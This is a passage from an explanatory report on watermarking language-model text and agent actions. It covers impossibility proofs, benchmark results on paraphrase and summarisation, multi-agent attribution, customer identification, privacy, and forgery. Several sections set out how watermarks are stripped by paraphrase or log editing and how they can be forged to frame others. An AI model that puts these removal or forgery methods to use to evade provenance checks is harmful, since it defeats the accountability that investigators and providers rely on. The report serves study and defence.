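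Their guarantee requires that the vocabulary grow with the length of the key and that the text have a constant entropy rate, meaning that each token has, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the maximum possible entropy. Without that entropy, they point out, an adversary could overwrite the few tokens that involved any choice. A payment call has only a few such tokens, so it does not meet the entropy condition.

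The constant share of edits that a watermark tolerates can also be tiny. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) extends the result to text written in bits, so the watermark no longer needs a large vocabulary. Even if every bit of text carries 0.8 bits of entropy, far more than in ordinary language, the watermark is guaranteed to survive only on the order of one edit per ten million bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent in the detector's running time is on the order of 10,000, so the paper proves that such watermarks exist, but nobody could run the detector.

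These proofs and the impossibility theorem are compatible because they measure change differently. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning the seven words of "Could you confirm the total for March?" into "Please tell us what we owe for last month's timber" takes nine word edits. By the standard of Zhang and colleagues, the two may be equally good responses. A scheme that tolerates edits to 5 per cent of the words protects a 200-word email against ten changed words. The first steps of the random path stay within that limit, but later steps exceed it without making the email worse.

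In Zhang and colleagues' terms, then, the edit-robust schemes are weak watermarks with unusually good proofs.

| Result | Changes it covers | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Any that keep the response as good | No watermark survives, if the two assumptions hold |
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions and deletions | A watermark can survive any substitution rate below one half, or any deletion rate below one |
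| Golowich and Moitra | Insertions, deletions and substitutions that an adversary chooses | A watermark can survive some constant share |
| Francati and colleagues | Random replacement of symbols | No watermark of this kind survives beyond an exact threshold |

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves the threshold without any assumption about judging quality. For a code with q possible symbols, the threshold is 1 − 1/q. If someone replaces every symbol with a random one, each has a 1/q chance of staying the same, so on average a share of 1 − 1/q changes and nothing of the original is left. For bits, the threshold is one half. Christ and Gunn reached that substitution rate, so nobody can improve on it for random changes to bits.

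Flipping half of a watermark's hidden bits usually takes a lot of damage to a text, but image watermarks are more fragile. Francati and colleagues found that one routine edit flipped about half of the bits in a recent image watermark and consistently erased it, while leaving the picture looking intact.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The most thorough challenge is *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), which tested both assumptions on text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

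To test the mixing condition, the researchers took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them up to a thousand times, and asked language models which of the two it had started from. If the altered text had become independent of its starting point, as mixing requires, the models could only have guessed. The first model was right in 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the starting response in the remaining 53. The altered texts were therefore still far from independent of their origins.

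This weakens the theorem's guarantee more than it protects the watermark, because the proof shows that mixing is sufficient for removal, not that it is necessary. An altered essay can keep its topic, its argument and most of its examples, which would easily identify its origin, and still lose the watermark pattern in its word choices. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the watermarks disappeared within 200 to 300 steps, which were probably too few for mixing.

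The results for quality judges are worse for the attacker. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automated judges with human verdicts on 795 altered texts. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4 per cent, which combines the share of good texts it accepted with the share of its acceptances that were right. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of steps, so the attacker either accepts bad changes or rejects good ones and makes no progress.

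They then ran the whole attack against three watermarks with seven ways of changing the text. It removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases on average. Human reviewers found that about 60 per cent of the reviewed successes had lost quality, which reduced the average to 10.5 per cent. The rate varied from zero to 49 per cent across the 21 combinations. The ten reviewers were volunteers, mostly with scientific backgrounds, and saw at most twenty texts per combination, so the individual figures are rough.

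Zhang and colleagues argued that checking a response is easier than writing one, and that better models would therefore help the attacker more than the defender. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that checking may be harder than writing for language models, because their training rewards plausible text over careful criticism. But they concede that cheap reasoning models could make the judges accurate enough. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much stronger, so the 77 per cent figure probably understates how accurate an attacker's judge could be in late 2026.

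Harel-Canada and colleagues also raise a problem that a better judge would not solve. Good responses may form separate islands, with no path between them that stays above the required quality. Suppose the purchasing agent can match suppliers to accounts by name or by reference number. Both scripts work, but a script halfway between them pays the wrong people. Larger changes could cross the gap, as could a path that briefly dips in quality, but the theorem as stated allows neither dips nor islands.

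An appendix to *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality judge for programs is unattainable, because it would have to check whether any given program behaves as its prompt requires. That's a fair objection to a theorem about every prompt, but in practice an attacker has one program and can usually run its tests. The paper's main finding is that changing how a program reads without changing what it does defeats a common family of code watermarks. An attacker who makes only such changes doesn't need a judge to check that the program still works.

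An easier objection to meet concerns tasks with only one good answer. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, no small change preserves the quality, so the second assumption fails. Zhang and colleagues reply that no watermark is possible there either, since the model has no alternative answers to choose between. They argue that any task with enough good answers to allow a watermark also lets an attacker change the output without lowering its quality.

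Golowich and Moitra aim their scheme at "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as an editor improving an article or a student with an essay due in an hour. They add that a sufficiently determined adversary could train a model without a watermark, which no watermark design can prevent. Zhang and colleagues agree that weak watermarks remain useful against people who make little effort.

This defence works better for accidents than for fraud. If the misdirected payment was a mistake, nobody had a reason to disguise the agent's email when it went out, and the firm can't now alter the supplier's copy. An employee might have corrected the greeting before sending it, but a good weak watermark is meant to survive many more edits than that. A fraudster planning to blame someone else would have had a reason to remove the watermark before sending the email.

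### Equivalent actions and executed ones

The proof does not depend on the output being text. An agent's output can be a trajectory, and the equivalent of a paraphrase is another sequence of tool calls that does the same job, like the swaps in AGENTWM. The judge then checks whether the task was done. If an operator controls the software around the model and can substitute equivalent sequences before the calls run, the theorem applies to a behavioural watermark just as it does to a watermark in an essay.

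Removing a watermark from actions is easier than removing one from text in one way and harder in another. Trajectories contain few decisions, so there are fewer equivalent versions to move between and mixing should be faster. But candidates are harder to judge, because an attacker can draft a thousand versions of an email but can't send a thousand trial payments. To find out whether a different sequence would work, the attacker must either predict the result or run the sequence on a copy of the system, which is easy to make for file operations and much harder to make for a bank.

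Once a bank has made a payment, however, nobody can reword it, and a second payment that would have served equally well is not a version of the first. But the firm can edit its own log of the payment.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker always has as much freedom to alter an output as the watermark had to shape it. This symmetry breaks with actions, because the attacker alters the record after the actions have taken effect. When the agent was deciding whether to email the supplier or edit the script first, both orders were possible and the key could determine which came first. Now the supplier has a timestamped email, so an editor who reverses the two steps in the firm's log may create a record that conflicts with the supplier's.

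Outside records protect only the steps they cover, though. Most steps where an agent has a real choice, such as which file to read first or whether to run an extra check, are recorded only on the firm's own server. An editor can rearrange those steps freely, because any log that agrees with the bank's and the supplier's records is equally plausible. In this case the outside records might fix one or two of the twenty yes-or-no choices that a one-in-a-million test needs.

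The published agent watermarks all assume limits on what an editor may do, which makes them weak in the technical sense. Huang et al. and An et al. design theirs to withstand missing steps. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) tests its identity watermark for agents in changing environments against rewording, deletion and synonym substitution. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* also allows for renamed tools but excludes changes to what the agent does, such as picking something up instead of exploring.

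The proof for that last scheme measures distance in meaning instead of words. The scheme sorts similar tools into groups, and its basic guarantee holds if rewording moves a tool's description by less than its margin, which is half the difference between its distances to the two nearest group centres. On the ToolBench tools, the average margin was 0.059, but rewording moved descriptions by 0.43 on average, so the guarantee covered almost none of them. Yet only 11.7 per cent of the reworded tools changed group, because nearly all of the movement was in directions that didn't affect the grouping. If a share ρ (rho) of the steps lands in the wrong group, the expected detection score shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. About three quarters of the score remains at 11.7 per cent, and none remains at one half, the same threshold that Francati and colleagues found for bits.

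Gao and colleagues' assumptions distinguish an agent's actions from the log of those actions. The reseller can edit the log but can't rerun the actions, and the edited log must still be useful to customers and consistent with the developer's billing records. Under these assumptions, they prove that erasing both of TRACE's channels requires changing the structure of the log. It also requires altering a constant share of the decision groups, each made up of a decision and the results logged after it, unless the reseller can identify the entries that contribute most to the score.

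They conclude that a reseller can launder the log only by corrupting the product. This barrier is economic and depends on customers who would notice. The furniture firm keeps its log for its own use, so it could shorten and reword the entries to hide the agent's part in the payment without losing any business.

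## How much rewriting do watermarks survive in practice?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns an editor who tries to remove a watermark, but nobody tries to remove the watermark from most of what agents write. People paste this text into reports, translate it or tidy it up, and other agents condense it for their own use. Any of these steps can unintentionally weaken a watermark.

### From typos to translation

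Copying a text leaves its tokens unchanged, so a watermark survives copy and paste. The broadest benchmark for heavier changes is *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which they extended in 2025. Its main test used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a collection of conclusions from academic papers. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and measured how many watermarked texts it still detected.

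| Change to the text | Green list | SynthID-Text | Aaronson's rule | Fixed green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Synonyms | 89% | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| Typos | 22% | 32% | 96% | 93% |
| Paraphrase of 20% of the text | 67% | 65% | 64% | 98% |
| Paraphrase of 40% of the text | 49% | 50% | 56% | 88% |
| Translation into French and back | 22% | 23% | 67% | 92% |

Typos do more damage than synonyms because a misspelt word usually breaks into several unfamiliar tokens, which also change the scores of the tokens after them. In Google's design, a token's score survives only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changed 10 per cent of the tokens at random, about 59 per cent of the scores would survive. If the editor changed 40 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the scores would survive. Real paraphrasers change words in clusters, which leaves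 more five-token runs intact. Scores based on a fixed green list don't depend on earlier tokens, so 60 per cent of them would survive a 40 per cent edit. Aaronson's rule depends on earlier tokens, but each surviving token provides more evidence, which is probably why it holds up so well against typos.

The fixed list survives ordinary paraphrase better than a list chosen by meaning, but neither holds up against rewriting designed to remove it. *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (Rastogi and Pruthi, 2024) tested two schemes designed to resist paraphrase, using 500 texts of 200 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection of the fixed green list fell from 99.3 per cent to 88.7 after a light paraphrase and 62.8 after a heavy one. Detection of the other scheme, which chooses its list according to the meaning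 of the preceding text, fell from 93.3 per cent to 45.5 and 24. When the rewriting was tailored to each watermark, detection of both dropped below 10 per cent.

A looser threshold detects some of the watermarks that ordinary paraphrase would otherwise hide. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the meaning-based scheme caught 62.3 per cent of the heavily paraphrased texts, up from 24 per cent, but it would also flag one in ten texts that have no watermark.

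### Better paraphrasers and shorter texts

The paraphraser in those tests was a specialised model that predates today's assistants. Liang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to paraphrase 100 texts per scheme that the detectors had already caught. After one rewrite, every scheme's detection rate was below 30 per cent. After a few more, even the fixed list and Aaronson's rule were below 15 per cent. Liang and colleagues suggest that a paraphraser this capable may fall outside the threat they were considering. That is hard to accept now, because an office worker who asks a chatbot to polish an email does the same thing with a stronger model, without trying to hide anything.

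Newer watermarks still often fail to survive paraphrasing. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. After a 7-billion-parameter model from another family paraphrased the texts, the detector caught 34.9 per cent of one watermarked model's texts and 57 per cent of another's. It flagged at most 1.1 per cent of unwatermarked texts paraphrased the same way.

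Watermarks survive rewriting better in longer texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested a watermark for models that don't write strictly from left to right, on texts averaging 275 tokens. Paraphrase by GPT-5-mini and translation through Chinese both weakened it, but longer texts recovered some of the signal. Watermarks in short texts are harder to detect even before anyone edits them. With green and red lists of equal size, a 200-token text needs 129 green tokens (65 per cent) to score four standard deviations above chance, while a 50-token text needs 40 (80 per cent).

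Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested texts of that length to see whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. Before any editing, the detectors caught 9 of 30 texts watermarked with a green list and 5 of 30 with a fixed list, both at the threshold of four standard deviations, and 6 of 30 with SynthID-Text. After a very small model paraphrased the texts, only 1 of 200 paraphrases of detected texts still triggered the detector. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, one of them a standard typing-test sentence.

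Thirty texts per scheme is a small sample, and the models that generated them were small. The SynthID-Text results come from an open-source version, not the one in Gemini. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that outside researchers rely on the open-source version because Gemini's own detector returned a yes or a no, without a score. Tamim and Khan's figures are therefore a poor guide to Google's product, but they do give reason for caution about 50-token messages.

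Results also vary with the model that wrote the text. Tamim and Khan point out that in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, the detection rate for a green-list watermark under the same attack was 85.8 per cent for a small OPT model and 33.4 per cent for a Llama 3 model. An expert witness quoting an error rate for the purchasing agent's email would need one that matched the email's model, settings and length, and any changes made to it since.

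### How agents erase watermarks by accident

Agents put text through more processing than people do, and many of the steps replace the wording altogether. Gao and colleagues note that a text watermark largely disappears when software turns a decision into a structured record. Watermarks can survive simpler reformatting. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, SynthID-Text remained detectable in 86 per cent of texts after software put every letter in lower case.

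One of these is compaction. A model can read only so much at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, often a summary. *You don't need long context* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes how this step can remove crucial information that the agent then has to find again. Any watermark in the replaced wording is also lost, unless the software keeps passages word for word.

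Handing work to another agent has a similar effect. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured the information six models lost when one agent passed what it had learned to the next. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it went away when each new summary drew on the original record. This preserves the facts but not the watermark, because each summary is still newly worded. But it requires someone to keep the original record, which is where a detector would have to look for the watermark.

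*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to testing summarising directly. Its watermarks come from instructions in the prompt that tell the model to write in a detectable pattern. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow three kinds of pattern, then had the responses summarised and expanded back to full length. They report the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

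| Change to the text | AUROC for the three patterns |
|---|---|
| None | 0.993 to 0.999 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.932 to 0.979 |
| One paraphrase | 0.873 to 0.897 |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 0.796 to 0.872 |
| Summary, then expansion | 0.597 to 0.887 |

Summarising did the most harm to two of the three patterns. These figures also make detection look better than it would be in practice. An AUROC of 0.757, the middle result for summaries, can go with very little detection at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Agents also seldom expand a summary again, so the detector would have far fewer tokens to work with. The results may not carry over to other watermarks in either direction, because SynthID-Text works on short runs of tokens, while a pattern that the model writes deliberately may survive rewording better.

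Huang and colleagues combined AgentMark with a text watermark, relying on the text watermark to survive rewriting and on AgentMark to handle missing log entries. The benchmarks suggest that text watermarks survive only light rewriting.

### A watermarked passage in a longer document

Watermarked words sometimes survive intact but are harder to detect because they are inside a much longer text. Suppose a report contains 400 tokens from a watermarked model, and each scores 0.3 higher on average in Aaronson's test than chance would produce, for a total surplus of 120. The standard deviation due to chance is the square root of the number of tokens tested, so the surplus is six standard deviations if the detector tests only those 400 tokens. It is less than two if the detector tests a whole 4,000-token report, and about one for a 12,000-token report.

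Liang and colleagues placed one watermarked block in human writing so that it made up a tenth of the text. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell to 4 per cent and the green list's to zero, while the rate for Aaronson's rule was still 86 per cent. When the block made up a quarter of the text, SynthID-Text's rate rose to 83 per cent.

*TextSeal*, Meta's scheme, searches for the watermarked part of a document instead of scoring only the whole. Its detector slides windows of several lengths, from 50 tokens up, across the text and picks out those with the strongest evidence of a watermark. The more windows it tries, the more likely one of them will look watermarked by chance. A 12,000-token document has roughly 960 windows, so keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1 per cent means holding each window to a rate of about one in 100,000.

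Meta's researchers inserted 400 watermarked tokens from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into Wikipedia articles. Scoring the whole document no longer detected the watermark at the 1 per cent significance level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Searching within the document for the watermarked passage still found it in 12,000 tokens, a result chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. In an 8,000-token document, the search also found the passage when it was split into two or three pieces, but five pieces of 80 tokens each were too short.

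*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) and *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) locate where a watermark starts and stops. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates how much of a text is watermarked, which is more useful when a person has edited throughout. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) identifies when the surviving evidence is too sparse and scattered for any method to locate it reliably.

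### Which agent wrote which part?

Several agents may contribute to one document, and the logs may be missing or private. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to recover each agent's contribution from the document alone.

1. Each agent gets its own key, which slightly shifts the probabilities of its tokens as it writes.
2. An auditor holds a registry that matches keys to agents.
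3. The auditor's software slides a 64-token window along the text and scores it under every key.
4. Where the best-matching key changes, the software marks a boundary, then assigns each stretch to the agent whose key fits best.

In the test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played four to six agents, which passed messages along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent, compared with 79 to 83 per cent for ordinary green lists with a separate key for each agent and 19 to 32 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which worked from the text without any keys. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference.

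The researchers also tested whether the recovered authorship would help identify the agent at fault in transcripts of failed tasks. The method that did best on intact transcripts identified the right agent 54 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 4 per cent when the agents' names were removed, and rose to 24 per cent when watermarks were used to restore them. The watermarks therefore made up for a good part of the loss, but an investigator relying on the result would still blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

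The method also looks robust to editing. Translation into French and back lowered the share of correctly assigned tokens by only 2.4 per cent, translation through Chinese by 5.3 per cent, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unwatermarked text by 5.6 per cent. But in those tests the researchers gave the software the start and end of each agent's passage. Picking the right agent is also easier than ordinary detection, which has to separate watermarked text from everything anyone else might have written. With four registered agents, a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. Because the software always chooses the best-fitting agent, it would presumably also assign a paragraph that the purchasing manager typed to one of the agents.

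The larger limitation is that the "final text" in the experiments consists of the agents' own passages joined end to end. In many real systems, the last agent reads everyone's contributions and writes a new answer, so the text contains only that agent's watermark. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens as rewriting gets heavier. They also assume that every agent cooperates, and leave deliberate suppression and forgery out of scope.

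### The supplier's email after a summary

Suppose the furniture firm's agent sent the timber supplier a 150-token email watermarked with Aaronson's rule, and most of its word choices were 90-to-10. The surplus would be about 39, or a little over three standard deviations. That would suggest a watermark but fall well short of the threshold for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate.

Now suppose the supplier uses its own agent to condense incoming mail into 40-token notes for the order system. The note repeats two ten-token phrases from the email word for word. If the detector needs the four preceding tokens to score each one, only six tokens in each phrase count. Those twelve tokens produce a surplus of about 3, or half a standard deviation. Unwatermarked text would reach that about three times in ten, so the watermark is practically undetectable in the note. This estimate is high, because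 a summary is most likely to repeat the invoice number, the amount and the firm's name, and the first agent had no choice about any of those.

The note may contain a different watermark, though. If the supplier's agent runs on a model that watermarks its text, the model developer's detector could correctly identify the note as that model's output. Someone who mistook the note for the email would then connect the wrong company with the request.

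If the supplier forwards the whole email inside a 3,000-token thread, the words survive, but the watermark would be hard to find with a blind search. The search would test about 240 windows, and one of them could easily reach three standard deviations by chance even in unwatermarked text. An investigator can avoid the search by cutting the email out at its headers and testing it alone. That works only if the supplier has kept the original, and an office that lets an agent file its correspondence may have kept only the note.

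## If a watermark is found, what does it prove, and against whom?

Suppose the timber supplier kept the original email, and the model company's detector finds a watermark in it. The investigator tracing the missing money has five questions to answer, and this result helps with the first two.

1. Was an AI involved? Very probably, but it may only have translated or rewritten a person's draft, which leaves the same kind of mark.
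2. Which provider's model was it? Very probably the one whose key fits, unless someone forged the mark.
3. Which deployment or session? A zero-bit mark is the same for every customer, so the result fits the furniture firm, the reseller's other clients and everyone else who uses the model.
4. On whose authority did it act? The mark depends only on the key and the words. The manager's instructions and the firm's rules have no effect on it.
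5. Is the record complete and unaltered? A watermark can survive small edits, so finding one doesn't rule them out. It also reveals nothing about other emails that someone has deleted.

The result therefore points to the model company, which had the least say in where the money should go. It is not evidence against the operator or the principal.

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, define precisely what it means for a text to come from a provider. They imagine a ledger that permanently records every prompt and response, and a fixed rule for which texts count as coming from it. The strictest rule accepts only exact passages from recorded responses. A perfect detector would flag only and all the texts that count under the chosen rule, so a false positive is a flagged text that doesn't count. A watermark is useful when no such ledger exists,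 or when someone who can't see the ledger needs to know whether a text came from the provider.

### How often is a positive result right?

An investigator needs to know how likely it is that a flagged text carries the watermark, which depends on how common the watermark is as well as on the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a company screens 10 million emails with a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary texts and catches half of the watermarked ones.

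| Share of emails with the mark | Emails with the mark | Correct hits | False hits | Hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 990 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but in the second, watermarked emails are so rare that false hits outnumber correct ones two to one.

In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds by 5,000, which is the 50 per cent detection rate divided by the 0.01 per cent false-positive rate. In a single dispute, the starting odds come from other evidence. If the investigator thought there was an even chance that the model had written the supplier's email, a positive result would raise that chance to 99.98 per cent. But the furniture firm doesn't deny having an agent that emails suppliers, so the result would mostly confirm what everyone already accepts. It would be more useful if the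 firm claimed that it had never used the model.

Running the detector again on the same text adds no evidence, because the score will be the same. An ordinary email that matches the key by chance will match it every time. Further evidence has to come from other texts, or from a second watermark with an independent key.

### One deployment among a million

The mark would have to carry a deployment number to identify the furniture firm. A provider with a million deployments needs 20 bits to number them, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Those bits are in addition to the evidence needed to detect the mark.

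A simple design gives every deployment its own key and tests each text against all the keys. Every extra key is another chance for an ordinary text to match by luck. If one key produces a false match in 1 text out of 10,000, then 2,000 keys produce at least one false match in about 18 per cent of texts, and a million keys do so for almost every text. To keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000, the provider would have to limit each of the million keys to a false-match rate of 1 in 10 billion. That takes about 33 bits of evidence, 20 more than the 13 needed for a single key.

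Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, measured how the number of identifiers affects false positives, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Their baseline detector used the highest score across all identifiers to decide whether a text was watermarked. Its false-positive rate rose from 17.8 per cent with 20 identifiers to 29.5 per cent with 2,000. Both rates are far too high for evidence, partly because the thresholds came from a search on sample data rather than a fixed limit on false positives. Fu and Russell then used some tokens only to show that a watermark was present and the rest to carry the identifier. When they required both signals, the false-positive rate no longer rose with the number of identifiers, and it was 9.5 per cent at 2,000. Identification became slightly less accurate because fewer tokens carried the identifier.

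*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) presents a scheme with proofs for both detecting a watermark and tracing it to a user. Its example is a chatbot that runs romance scams. If a messaging platform detects the watermark and bans the bot, the scammer moves to another platform. An identifier in the messages would let the model company close the scammer's account, or let the police find its owner. Testing a separate key for each customer would be too slow for a service such as ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time.

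Their scheme instead has two keys for each bit of the identifier, one for 0 and one for 1, so a million customers need only 40 keys. The software marks each customer's text with the 20 keys for that customer's number, and the detector recovers the number by finding which key of each pair is present. A short passage is still enough to show that the text is watermarked, but identifying the customer takes a longer one. The proof requires the amount of surviving text to grow in proportion to the number of bits times the security parameter. With 20 bits and a parameter of 128, that means thousands of blocks of text, each with enough freedom in its wording to carry a mark. A scammer's messages to many victims might together contain that much text, but one email to a timber supplier would not.

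Several customers might also combine their outputs to hide who wrote what. Cohen and colleagues address this with fingerprinting codes, which they compare to marking films. A distributor puts a different sequence of marks in the scenes of each reviewer's copy, so a pirated version spliced from several copies can still be traced to one of the culprits. Their scheme similarly identifies at least one of the colluding customers and no innocent ones. It isn't guaranteed to identify more than one, and the amount of text required grows faster than the square of the number of colluders.

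How much text does identification need at the very least? Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, answered this for distortion-free watermarks. Suppose every customer has an independent random key, and the key determines the whole response to a given prompt. The chance that an innocent customer's key would have produced exactly the same text is then the probability that the ordinary model gives that text. With N customers, the detector should name someone only if that probability is below δ/N, where δ (delta) is the acceptable chance of accusing anybody innocent. If h is the average entropy per token, the text needs about

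log₂(N/δ) / h

tokens. For a million customers and a δ of one in a thousand, the top of the fraction is 30 bits. Tokens with 90-to-10 choices have 0.47 bits each, so 64 of them would do. The payment call with its 51 possible forms has only about 0.57 bits, so an investigator would have to pool more than fifty independent calls.

A 150-token email to the supplier would meet that standard, but only if the detector knows the model's probabilities, which requires having the prompt, and the text is exactly as the model wrote it. Li and colleagues leave the case of edited text open. They also prove that, within a range of lengths, a text can be reliably identified as machine-made but not traced to a particular customer. In the simplest case, detecting one key at a false-positive rate of one in a million takes twenty free yes-or-no choices. Naming one of a million customers with the same overall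 chance of a false accusation takes forty.

Practical schemes do less well. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a simulation of 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, with unused identifiers added to estimate results for larger numbers of users. With 100,000 identifiers and a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector found the right user for half of the unedited texts. The paper separately counts false accusations, in which the detector flags a watermarked text but names the wrong user. There were none at that scale, because a threshold strict enough to exclude ordinary text also excluded weak matches to the wrong user.

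Most of these methods assume that a text has a single source. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) points out that a detector for mixed texts must decide which key, if any, produced each token. This applies when one agent drafts an email and another adds the payment details.

Even an identifier that led to the furniture firm would not distinguish the purchasing manager from a bookkeeper who used the same agent.

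### What identification costs in privacy

A watermark that can identify a scammer can also identify any other user. Fu and Russell give the example of someone who asks a model to rephrase a text so that nobody can recognise the author. An identifying watermark would let the key holder trace the new version back to the account that made it. They also see a case for such watermarks, if providers disclose them, because a company that could trace spam after the fact would have less reason to monitor every customer's requests.

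Even a watermark that contains no information about users can worry people. Anthropic's introduction of such a watermark for text led to accusations of surveillance, according to *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026). Han and Hashimoto argue that precise detection can be self-defeating, because people who feel watched paraphrase their text, which removes the watermark.

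Han and Hashimoto propose a watermark that is deliberately too weak to incriminate anyone. Under an ordinary distortion-free scheme, the key holder can get very strong evidence from one text. Their scheme limits that evidence by requiring that, with the key fixed, the probability of any particular response differ from its probability under the unwatermarked model by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) sets the level of privacy.

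One watermarking method puts a single bit in a whole response. A keyed function labels every possible response green or red. The software returns every green response the model writes. It returns a red one with probability e^−ε and otherwise has the model write another. Suppose half of all responses are green and ε is 1. The software keeps 37 per cent of red responses, so about 73 per cent of what it returns is green. If an investigator thought a text had a 50 per cent chance of being watermarked, finding it green would raise that to only 59 per cent.

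The bias is easy to see across many texts. If a fifth of a collection is watermarked, about 54.6 per cent of its tokens should be green, and an analyst can estimate the watermarked share from that figure. In tests on general web text with ε at 1, the estimates were typically off by about four percentage points. With only 100 essays and ε at 2, they were off by about eleven.

A school system could use this to find out how much of its homework comes from a model. The furniture firm couldn't use it at all, by design. Both purposes rely on the same evidence, so any rule that protects an innocent author from the key holder also protects a guilty one.

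### Forgery, and who can be framed

A watermark's false-positive rate assumes that people write without reference to the key. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* points out that this assumption excludes anyone who has seen watermarked text, which by now is nearly everybody. Researchers have shown that someone without the key can learn a watermark's pattern from enough of the model's past outputs. That person can then forge the watermark on text the model never wrote, and the 1-in-10,000 false-positive rate no longer applies.

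Forgery most obviously harms the provider. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes someone who uses an open model to write text that denies historical events or promotes violence, then adds a company's watermark so that the company's model appears to have written it. If the watermark identifies a customer, a forger can frame that customer. If the watermark is in an agent's actions, a marketplace might ban an honest company's shopping agent for someone else's fraud. Forgery also helps guilty parties, because once people know it is possible, the real sender of a message can claim that the watermark is fake.

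Non-repudiation means that a sender can't credibly deny having produced something. A watermark provides this only if nobody else could have made it. Most text watermarks don't meet this requirement because they use the same secret key for marking and detection. Someone who can rebuild a green list to count a text's green tokens can also choose green tokens while writing. If the model company gives its key to a court's expert, the expert could forge the watermark, and so could anyone who stole the key. If the company keeps the key, the court has to trust the company's detection result.

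*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* calls this a conflict of interest, since a company accused of producing a text would be the one testing it. In the furniture dispute, the model company would have a reason to report no watermark if finding one could lead to a claim against it. The supplier would also have to hand over its private correspondence for testing. A watermark based on a digital signature avoids both problems because anyone can check it, though only the company can make it.

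Song and Shahabi expect that an unforgeable watermark would be strong enough evidence to stop a provider from denying that a text came from its model. When they wrote in December 2025, no scheme combined unforgeability with useful resistance to editing. Two months later, they and a colleague published one in *Unforgeable Watermarks*. It uses a new kind of signature that still verifies after some of the text has been substituted, but fails for any text very different from everything the model wrote. The scheme tolerates only substitutions, so an inserted sentence could still defeat it.

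The scheme can also recover the original passage. If someone had changed only the account number in the agent's email, an investigator could see that the model had written a different number and blame whoever changed it. This partly answers the fifth question for one message, but not for a whole log.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery* proposes making forgery harder by having the provider choose at random among several secret keys for each response. A forger who learns from a mixture of responses tends to reproduce several keys' patterns, so the detector rejects as forged any text that matches more than one key. The paper proves a limit on forgery that doesn't weaken as the forger collects more samples, provided that the keys behave alike and their tests are independent.

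In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) conclude that no signature-based watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. They therefore tested a compromise for companies that want outsiders to be able to check text now, which is to publish an ordinary detector. The risk of forgery depended on how much the detector revealed. Against Aaronson's rule with one key, at most 0.6 per cent of forgeries succeeded when the detector answered only yes or no, but up to 56 per cent succeeded when it showed a score for every token. Showing an overall probability score was about as dangerous as showing the token scores.

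Their compromise uses two keys, each for about half of the tokens, and publishes a detector for only one of them. Genuine text scores about equally well on both keys. A forger who relies on the public detector can raise only the public score, so the company can run a private test for the imbalance. With the strongest forgery method, almost every text passed the public detector, but the private test caught most of the forgeries. Since only the company can run the private test, a court would still have to trust the company whenever somebody alleged forgery.

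### Binding a mark to a session

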